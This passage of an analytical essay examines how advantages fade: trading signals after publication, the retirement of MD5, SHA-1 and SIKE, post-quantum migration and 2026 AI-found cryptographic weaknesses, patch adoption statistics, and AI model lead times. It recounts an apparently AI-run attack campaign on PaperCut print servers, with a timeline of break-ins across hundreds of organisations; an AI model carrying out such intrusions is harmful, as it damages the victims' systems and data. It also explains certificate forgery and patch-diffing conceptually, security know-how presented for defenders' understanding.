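Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, found a similar decline with TimesFM, an AI model that forecasts sequences of numbers. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. Zhang retrained the model every week on the latest 12 months of market data, so outdated knowledge is a less likely explanation. Zhang attributes the decline to competitors using the same signals, but it did not begin when the model was released or speed up abruptly afterward.

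Other signals held up better. Zarattini and Barbon (2025) asked ChatGPT whether recent news supported a momentum purchase. The strategy beat ordinary momentum even in the period after the model's training data ended. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) compares several systems in which AI agents search for signals and measures the correlation between predicted and actual returns. The correlation stayed near 0.02 for AlphaCrafter, which keeps revising its collection of signals, and for Tang's system, which rejects signals too similar to known ones. It declined for a third system, RD-Agent.

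A language model may also do well in a test because its training text covers the test period and it remembers how events turned out. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, cites research in which the performance of language-model strategies fell by 50% or more outside the period used to develop them. Such a drop can look like crowding even if no competitor has found the signal. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided testing GPT-4 on events it might remember by using only headlines published after its training data ended.

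A fund can keep its advantage even after one of its signals stops working. According to *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), hedge funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's release earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more than those that did not. Other kinds of funds gained nothing, although they could use the same tools. The study attributes the gain partly to the hedge funds' AI staff. Funds with such staff can replace fading signals with new ones, as Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund did for decades.

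### Why about half the return survives

Chen and colleagues found that signals attributed to risk in the original papers did worse than other signals after the period covered by the original data. This counts against risk as an explanation for why published signals keep part of their return. If that part were payment for taking a risk, competition would not remove it, because investors would still want compensation.

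The cost of competing is a more likely reason. Betting against a small, volatile company is expensive and can lose a lot of money before the price corrects, so investors stop while some of the gain is left. There may also be too few investors to remove the rest. Goncalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out of Sample Alphas*, calculate that investors who combine many known signals can still earn excess returns, and that their demand is too small to eliminate those returns.

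A constant half-life poorly predicts a signal's later returns. Under Meng and Chen's formula, the return would keep halving until almost nothing was left, but published signals lost a large part of their return within a few years and then roughly levelled off. On average, they kept 42% of their return after publication in McLean and Pontiff's data, and 52% after the original sample period in Chen and colleagues' data.

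## How broken cryptography is replaced

A published attack on a cryptographic method tends to become more useful over time, unlike a trading signal, which loses value when others learn of it. Other researchers improve the attack, and computing gets cheaper. The attack stops being useful only when people stop relying on the method, which has taken anywhere from no time at all to more than 20 years.

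### The steps of a replacement

After researchers publish an attack on a cryptographic method, confidence in it falls. Cryptographers or a standards body choose a successor, programmers add it to their software, and eventually the software rejects the old method. Website certificates show why this last step matters.

When a browser connects to a bank, it receives a certificate, a file that identifies the bank's cryptographic key. A certificate authority, a company that the browser's maker trusts, has signed the certificate. The authority signs only the certificate's fingerprint, computed with a hash function. An attacker who can make two certificates with the same fingerprint can ask the authority to sign the harmless one and then copy the signature onto the other.

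Customers are safe from forged certificates that exploit a broken hash function only when their browsers reject that function altogether. Even if a bank moves to a certificate with a better function, an attacker can still present a forged one that uses the old function, and a browser that hasn't stopped accepting it will be fooled. But browser makers hesitate to reject the old function while many honest websites still use it, and website owners hesitate to switch while many visitors have browsers that don't support the new one.

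### MD5: collisions in 2004, forgeries in 2008 and 2012

Ronald Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented MD5 collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that produce the same output. The inputs were meaningless strings, so nobody could yet forge a document with them. MD5 already had two successors, SHA-1 from 1995 and the stronger SHA-2 family, which became a standard in 2002. Still, when a group of researchers collected 30,000 website certificates in 2008, about 9,000 used MD5.

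Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger worked out how to give two files the same fingerprint, even if the files began with different text chosen by the attacker. With four others, they used this method to create their own certificate authority. They asked RapidSSL, a real authority, for an ordinary website certificate after preparing a second certificate with the same fingerprint that let its holder sign certificates for any website. This required predicting the serial number and time that RapidSSL would write into the first certificate. RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence and took exactly six seconds to issue each one, so the team predicted both correctly after a few attempts. Each attempt took a day or two on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

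The group announced the forgery on 30 December 2008, and RapidSSL stopped using MD5 the same day. Browsers already accepted SHA-1, so the company only had to change its own settings, which it could have done at any time in the previous four years.

Others were slower to stop using MD5. In May 2012 investigators discovered Flame, spying software that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. One of Microsoft's licensing services still relied on MD5, which allowed Flame's makers to use a collision to forge a Microsoft certificate. Windows computers then accepted Flame as an official update. Microsoft withdrew trust in the certificates within a week. Stevens found that the collision came from an unpublished variant of the attack, so Flame's makers must have had skilled cryptographers of their own.

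Firefox began to reject MD5 certificates in October 2012, and Microsoft blocked them on most Windows computers in February 2014. But RADIUS, a protocol that many companies and internet providers use to control access to their networks, still relied on MD5. In July 2024, 20 years after MD5 was broken, researchers used MD5 collisions to forge RADIUS login approvals.

### SHA-1: from 2005 to the end of 2030

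A SHA-1 fingerprint has 160 bits, so finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 computations. In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that needs 2^69 computations, 2,048 times fewer. That was still too many for anyone to carry out, but in 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010. It later moved the deadline to the end of 2013.

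SHA-2 was already available to replace SHA-1, but old equipment delayed the switch. Windows XP could not check SHA-2 certificates until an update in 2008. In December 2015, Facebook estimated that 3 to 7% of the browsers in use still could not handle them. Certificate authorities had agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates from January 2016. But the following month Mozilla, which makes Firefox, allowed an exception for the payment company Worldpay because about 10,000 of its card terminals could not use anything newer.

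Chrome began rejecting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017. On 23 February, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first SHA-1 collision, a pair of PDF files with different contents and the same fingerprint. Finding it took about 2^63 computations. Firefox rejected SHA-1 for all its users the next day, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May.

Browsers took 12 years to drop SHA-1, compared with eight or nine for MD5. They avoided harm because the attack on SHA-1 took just as long to become practical, whereas usable attacks on MD5 had arrived within four years. SHA-1 stayed in use longer outside browsers. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin made two files with different chosen beginnings collide, using rented computing that cost about $75,000. The MD5 forgeries had relied on the same kind of collision. NIST announced in December 2022 that it would retire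 SHA-1 completely at the end of 2030, almost 26 years after the first attack.

### SIKE: broken before anyone depended on it

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it as a candidate for a future standard. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

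In SIKE, each user's secret is a route through a huge network of elliptic curves. Users publish the end of their route and some extra points that show how the route transforms the starting curve. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to turn those points into a test of whether a guessed step was right, so an attacker could work out the route one step at a time. Larger keys did not help much, since the attack broke even the largest version in less than a day.

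SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure, and almost nothing had to be replaced. NIST had already chosen another method, Kyber, as its main standard for the same purpose. Google and Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for millions of sites, had tried SIKE on live traffic in 2019, but only in a hybrid with an older method. Anyone who had recorded that traffic would still have to break the older method to read it.

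SIKE suffered by far the most complete break of the three, but the break did the least damage. Having a successor ready avoids the years it takes to design, examine and standardise one, and if no deployed systems use the broken method, none need replacing. SHA-1 had a successor, but billions of devices used SHA-1, some of which nobody could update. RapidSSL needed only hours to switch because others had already done the slow work of getting a newer method into browsers.

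### Replacing a method before the attack exists

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography have protected most internet connections for decades. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, and the same approach works against elliptic curves. Nobody has built such a computer, but governments have already begun replacing both systems because the switch takes so long.

The move to quantum-resistant cryptography started slowly. According to Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the NSA, America's codebreaking agency, urged users in 2005 to switch from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it advised those who had not yet switched to save their money for quantum-resistant methods. None had been standardised, so NIST ran a public process to find some and released the first three standards in 2024. ML-KEM, based on Kyber,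 lets two computers agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which is based on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

Governments set most of the current deadlines in 2025 and 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 with separate deadlines for keys and signatures (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST published its final timetable that October in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026).

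| Systems | Deadline for the switch |
|---|---|
| New equipment for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Most sensitive US federal systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures |
| Everything under NIST's standards | old methods deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| United Kingdom | 2031 for the highest priorities, 2035 for the rest |
| European Union | end of 2030 for high-risk systems, 2035 for as many others as feasible |

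"Deprecated" means that users may keep using a method but accept a risk by doing so. NIST's 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes after 2030. The final version covers all approved sizes, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

Adoption depends heavily on who controls the software. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, up from just over half in October 2025. A few companies make nearly all browsers and update them automatically. A browser and a server can also use ML-KEM as soon as both support it.

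Signatures are harder to replace because of the same problem that kept MD5 and SHA-1 in use. Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptography code of the programming language Go, points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that signatures become secure only when a system no longer trusts any vulnerable certificate. He adds that ML-DSA is much less widely available than ML-KEM. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that military and intelligence systems present a further difficulty because their owners may have to keep equipment running for decades.

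### Data recorded now and decrypted later

An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until someone finds a way to read it. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this, according to a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). A new standard protects only messages sent after the switch, so an attacker who can break the old encryption can use that advantage on recorded messages for as long as copies exist.

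The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to three periods. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years that the switch will take, and z the years until an attack becomes practical. Some secrets will come out too early if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 10 years, the hospital needs 8 years to switch, and an attack becomes practical in 12 years. Records sent in the first two years will no longer be sensitive by then, but those sent in the next six years (10 + 8 − 12) will be exposed. If the hospital switched in 4 years, only two years of records would be exposed. In both cases, the switch would be complete well before the attack became practical.

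The threat matters more for secrets that must be kept longer. Bellovin is not worried that someone might read an Amazon purchase history in 75 years, but the NSA has secrets it wants to keep at least that long.

This problem is less severe for signatures. A forged signature is useful only if someone's software accepts it when checking it, so a system that rejects the old method in time loses nothing. This is a good reason to replace key agreement first, as the American deadlines require.

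### Weaknesses found by AI in 2026

AI systems were finding errors in cryptographic software before they began to find flaws in the underlying mathematics. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. The attack recovered a HAWK-256 secret key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). HAWK-256 was a version set as a challenge for researchers, and no production system used it. NIST did not drop HAWK at the time.

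The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and Claude made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires encrypting an impractical amount of data chosen by the attacker, so maintainers had nothing to change.

In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reported that AI agents had found failures in eight published designs. One design gave two readable messages of the same length the same fingerprint. Another, a voting protocol, failed to stop voters from proving how they had voted, which makes it possible to sell a vote.

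#### The lattice results

The results Anthropic published on 30 November concerned the new standards themselves. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and give them extra structure to keep keys short. An internal version of Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For lattices made of a fixed number of blocks, each of size n, the algorithm's running time is n^O(log n), which grows far more slowly with n than the exponential time of earlier attacks.

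That would matter if the standards gained strength by increasing n, but they keep n at 256 and add more blocks. Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to a panel of cryptographers, who assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. CIRG expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten real systems.

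NIST (2026) responded within days that it remained confident in its standards. CIRG advised users to continue the switch, choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods in hybrids and build systems that let them replace one method with another quickly. It also asked NIST to standardise more alternatives with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient. A replacement would then be ready if the lattice standards failed.

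#### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. The agencies named no methods and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

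Valsorda concludes from the NSA's accompanying guidance that an attack that runs on ordinary computers has broken or badly weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The NSA told operators to look for systems that use these curves, but it still accepts two stopgaps, RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the larger curve P-384. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same two options. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one of the 256-bit curves was broken. Cryptographers use "broken" even when an attack is impractical.

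A replacement was ready, whatever the weaknesses are. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share those weaknesses. Preparing for quantum computers that don't yet exist had shortened the response to a different attack. The two companies moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla also sped up, and NIST promised a faster timetable five weeks after publishing its previous one.

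Unlike the researchers who broke MD5, SHA-1 and SIKE, the companies are withholding their methods. This keeps attackers from copying them, but it also leaves users unsure what to replace first. Soghoian, a privacy researcher, worries that organisations will rush the replacement and cause outages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing their progress with the government since the summer, and that some officials feared China would steal the work.

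The NSA asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their AI research on codebreaking, and they have paused it, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first.

A pause might limit what thieves can take, but it can't stop others from making the same discoveries. Two companies had already found weaknesses independently, and the Chinese company MiniMax published an account of its own model's codebreaking in November. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI know which methods are weak, but even they may need until June 2027 to replace them in their own systems.

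## How software patches end the usefulness of an exploit

Most software flaws are much easier to fix than a broken cryptographic method, because the maker can change the code without anyone having to agree on a new standard. Each patched system is safe from the exploit, even if neighbouring systems are not. But someone has to install the patch on every system, and many systems get it late or never.

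### From discovery to installation

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers check the report and, as the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) explains, agree on a timeline with the researcher. Both sides keep the flaw secret until the agreed date, an arrangement known as an embargo. During the embargo, the maintainers write and test a patch, and sometimes give it to distributors and large hosting companies before its public release.

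On the agreed day they release the patch with an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. Each operator then has to learn about the patch, test it, install it and often restart the software. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) warns that installing a patched copy of PHP does not protect processes still running the old one.

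If attackers find the flaw first, the maker may learn about it only from a victim, sometimes years later.

For an attacker who will accept any victim, the value of an exploit depends on how many systems it still works on:

value(t) = value(0) × S(t).

Here S(t) is the share of vulnerable systems that nobody has repaired or shielded by time t. If 10,000 servers have a flaw and their owners patch 6,500 of them within four weeks, the exploit keeps 35% of its value.

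The formula does not fit an attacker targeting one particular organisation. That attacker needs only one vulnerable server, so the exploit stays useful until the organisation has patched every vulnerable server the attacker can reach.

### How quickly organisations install patches

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. The security company Qualys records each instance of a listed flaw on a customer's system and notes when the customer repairs it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion of these records, which Qualys supplied for the telecommunications company Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives Verizon's own figures, which cover 13,000 organisations.

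| Flaws in CISA's catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
| Flaws that organisations repaired completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to repair a flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |
| Total instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

After 28 days, 35% of instances are still open, and the share eventually levels off at about 9%, leaving roughly 47 million instances that nobody is likely to repair soon. If organisations kept patching at the average rate of the first 28 days, halving the number of open instances about every 18 days, only about one in 1,000 would remain open after six months.

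Qualys also reports a median of nine days between detecting an instance of a flaw and fixing it. Verizon's 43 days is longer because it measures how long an organisation takes to fix every instance. If an organisation has five vulnerable servers, and each independently has a 50% chance of being patched within nine days, the chance that all five are patched by then is about 3%.

Verizon's previous report looked at flaws in edge devices, such as the equipment employees use to connect from home. Organisations worked hard to fix these flaws but fully repaired only about 54% of them within the year, according to ASIS International.

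The decline in 2025 came from a larger workload. Organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year, and the median stayed at nine days, but the total number of instances had risen from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. The share still open after 28 days fell from 45% in the first of those years to 35% in 2025. Because the total had grown, the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million, which left attackers with about six times as many targets even though defenders had become faster. Qualys's customers pay for help with finding flaws, so other organisations are probably slower.

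### What a negative time to exploit means

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, publishes a widely quoted average time to exploit. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and the estimate for 2025 is −7 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026* that attacks now routinely begin before a patch exists.

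It does not follow that attackers usually beat the patch. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year. They attack eight of them 5 days after the patch and the other two 55 days before it. The mean is

(8 × 5 − 2 × 55) / 10 = −7 days,

although the patch came first for eight of the ten. A few long-running secret attacks can outweigh many attacks that came later.

The average also leaves out flaws with no observed attacks, because they have no time-to-exploit value. The security company VulnCheck finds evidence of attacks for only about 1.4% of disclosed flaws. At that rate, an average based on ten exploited flaws would leave out about 700 others.

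VulnCheck's figures for exploited flaws are also less alarming. In 2025, attackers used about 29% of the flaws on or before the day they were published, according to GreyNoise's *Threat Insights*. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the median time from publication to first attack was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026.

VulnCheck and Mandiant are probably counting different sets of flaws. If half of the flaws were first attacked at least 120 days after publication, the 29% attacked early would have to have been attacked more than seven months before publication on average to bring the mean down to −7 days. Both series show attackers getting faster, but Mandiant's mean could fall either because attackers are exploiting patched flaws sooner or because zero-days make up more of the flaws they use.

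VulnCheck's two percentages together suggest that attackers had used about 4 in every 1,000 disclosed flaws by publication day. The figure is rough because nobody observes every attack. Those few flaws can do disproportionate harm. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Attackers kept using them after patches were released. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more began afterwards.

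### What attackers learn from a patch

Anyone can compare a program before and after an update, see what changed and work out which mistake the change corrects. This used to take considerable skill and time, which gave operators a head start on installing the update. Makers can't easily prevent this comparison, because a patch has to reach everyone who runs the software, including attackers. If a maker concealed what a patch was for, operators would have less reason to install it quickly.

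Attackers now appear to use AI for much of this work. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly writing exploits for dangerous known flaws, and saw no flood of new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and advisories than to look for unknown flaws.

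An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven.

Working demonstration code speeds attackers up further. KIberblick cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that 88% of attacks using public demonstration code began within 48 hours of the code's publication. An operator who waits for a weekly maintenance day may be attacked before installing the patch.

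Embargoes are also under strain. Schneier quotes the programmer Simon Willison as saying that open-source projects will need new ways to handle flaws if people can turn a rumour into an exploit so quickly.

### PaperCut, August and September 2026

The AI-run attack on print-management software described earlier targeted PaperCut. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) describes PaperCut's first warning, and SC Media reports that emergency patches came out the same day. The rest of this timeline comes from GreyNoise, which tracked the attacker's server.

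| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut warns customers and releases patches; other attackers have already struck some of them |
| 31 August, 14:44 | A new attacker sets up a workspace and downloads the advisory and both versions of the software |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts and reaches 78 organisations in the first hour |
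| 1 September, 17:01 | A Cloudflare firewall stops an attack on one target |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers broken into |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

Accounts of the damage differ partly because they count different things. GreyNoise identified 395 victim organisations, which ran at least 440 compromised servers, but there were other victims it could not identify.

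This attacker started four days after the patches came out and finished within two more days. If PaperCut's customers patched at the nine-day median in Qualys's data, more than half of the vulnerable servers would still have been open, so the attacker could have succeeded without a secret flaw by acting before those customers patched.

The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 print servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 victims. Each of those takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. In most other cases the attacker had not followed up by the time GreyNoise last looked, which gave GreyNoise and its partners time to warn victims. GreyNoise does not know whether the attacker planned to use the access or pass it on.

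Stolen passwords would have kept working after a victim installed the patch, until someone changed them. Some intruders also leave software behind. Kutscher describes espionage groups whose hidden programs on network equipment survive reboots and ordinary clean-up, in some cases for nearly 400 days.

Criminals who specialise in breaking into computer systems now often work directly with the groups that do the damage. The median time between the break-in and the second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so a patch that arrives an hour later does little to help that victim.

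### PHP, October 2026

In the PHP case, the defenders had a patch almost ready when the attacks began. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, they tried to protect the companies that run the most servers by getting the patch to them before the public release. If this works, S is already well below 1 on the day attackers can study the patch.

The PHP flaws became known before the embargo ended. Rumours spread on social media, and a forum user who did not know about the embargo shared the news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif, the firm that had reported the flaws, also published a video of its exploit by mistake. Copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

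CrowdSec, which sells a firewall, recorded the next day almost hour by hour.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First known attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October | Details and demonstration code leak |
| 21 October, 10:13 | CrowdSec releases a filter that blocks requests resembling the attack |
| 21 October, 10:37 | The filter blocks its first request |
| 21 October, 13:34 | The two flaws appear in the CVE list |
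| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the patches |
| 22 October, 10:00–15:00 | 405 new addresses send attack requests, most of them from a group already known for attacking another flaw |
| 25 October | The total reaches 1,187 addresses, with about 130 new ones a day |

Filters of this kind provide temporary protection. They leave the flaw in place and may miss a new version of the attack, but an operator can switch one on without changing the underlying program. CrowdSec's filter was available 3 hours and 47 minutes before the patches.

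Other operators, including companies and governments, took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday. Krazit (2026) notes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many did so before the patches were out. Taking a site offline protects it completely, but visitors can't use it.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said reports of working exploits had justified the company's early release of repaired images. Barnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. The PHP Foundation had examined several supposed exploits on the Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

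As of 26 October, there were no public reports of mass exploitation. SC Media UK describes 35 break-ins to a researcher's decoy servers, which were set up to make the attack easier. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. A research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests, with the busiest hour so far on the morning of 26 October.

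Patching only partly explains this outcome. The flaws were hard to exploit, and the public exploits did not work reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had one that did, but kept it private. Whittaker thinks the embargo helped and that defenders were also lucky. If a reliable exploit had leaked on 20 October, there would have been many more victims even with the same response.

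Many PHP systems may also stay vulnerable. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, including at least 758,000 with versions too old to receive the patches. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched. By early November, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers. A month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction.

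### The load on defenders in 2026

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws disclosed in 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws, although Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounts for only about 0.5% of the year's flaws.

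Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of the flaws researchers disclose, so the number of exploited flaws has grown roughly in step with the number disclosed. VulnCheck listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026. Google's figure of 141 comes from a much narrower count, so the two are not comparable.

Large organisations have had to hire people and install patches in bulk. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft repaired a record 622 flaws on a single day in July and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. The paper cites reporting that links the outages to hurried patching, but the evidence so far does not establish the cause of each one.

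If hurried patches do cause outages, operators have to weigh that risk against the risk of an attack. Testing a patch for a week protects them from a faulty update but leaves them open to the exploit for that week. The best choice depends on how soon an attack is likely, which operators rarely know.

Maintainers are short of time too. Since 26 October, curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast range of devices, has accepted private reports only for its most serious flaws. Researchers report the rest in public, where more people can help fix them. Over 90% of the reports curl received in recent years fell below the new threshold, so the project has given up secrecy for most of its flaws to save effort on each one.

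### Whether patching still keeps up

The argument that patching no longer ends an exploit's usefulness rests mainly on organisations' limited capacity to patch. According to Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the median organisation in Verizon's data faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before and took longer to repair them. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that software flaws had also become the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed, ahead of stolen passwords at 13%. Verizon's data mostly come from before the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, so the pressure on organisations has probably increased since.

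Verizon suggests that Qualys's curves may show something like an upper limit on the speed of any process in which people have to choose patches, approve them and wait for a maintenance window. Abbasi agrees and argues that hiring more staff will not close the gap. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its nine-day median held steady while the workload grew by 78% in a year.

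An organisation needs to repair only a small fraction of the 100,000 flaws, because most are in software it doesn't use and attackers ignore nearly all the rest. In June, CISA told federal agencies to rank flaws using four questions: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to install the patch and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Patching within three days would have stopped the PaperCut campaign that began on 31 August, but not the attacks that came before the patch was released.

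Picking the right flaws to patch in advance is harder. In 2025, Qualys's customers repaired 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed those flaws as exploited, 30% more than in 2024. But these early repairs fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of all instances.

Forecasts also differ. In November, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs that the wave of AI-prompted patches had peaked. That month, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, predicted a much larger wave within months, with too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

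The evidence that patching protects an individual organisation is much stronger than the evidence that it protects the internet as a whole. An operator who repairs exposed systems within a few days avoids most attacks on known flaws, since even the fast PaperCut attacker needed four days to begin. But an opportunistic attacker can still target slower operators, and the number of systems still vulnerable after four weeks has grown sixfold. Installing patches automatically would help those operators most, because many of them have nobody to read an advisory, but one faulty patch could then break all of their systems on the same day.

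## How quickly rivals match a leading AI model

A company that falls behind in AI has to build a better model, which it has usually started long before it learns how good its rival's next model is. The same lead can therefore seem to last months by one measure and days by another.

### Measuring a lead in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gaps in this score can be converted into time. A follower's lag is the time since the frontier, the best model released so far, first reached the follower's score.

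For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scores 152, on 16 June 2026. The frontier had passed 152 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so GLM-5.2 was seven months behind. A month later another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, which scores 157. The frontier had reached that level in March, so the lag fell to a little over four months.

Both are open-weight models, and most published lags compare such models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. The lag grows daily and drops with each new release, so an average is more informative than the lag on any one date. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. One open-weight model took 14 months to match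 GPT-4, while in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year. This is weak evidence that the lag had widened, because four months is within the earlier interval and the methods differ slightly.

Both estimates favor a short lag, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better, given the noise in the scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag in 2026 rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

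Among the leading companies, gaps close much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, while the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year, this lead was worth

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

of progress. Yet by 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

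OpenAI can't have built that model in a week. Both companies had been working on their next models at the same time, and Anthropic finished slightly earlier. The size of Anthropic's lead was 4.3 months, but its window, the time before a rival released an equally good model, was about eight days.

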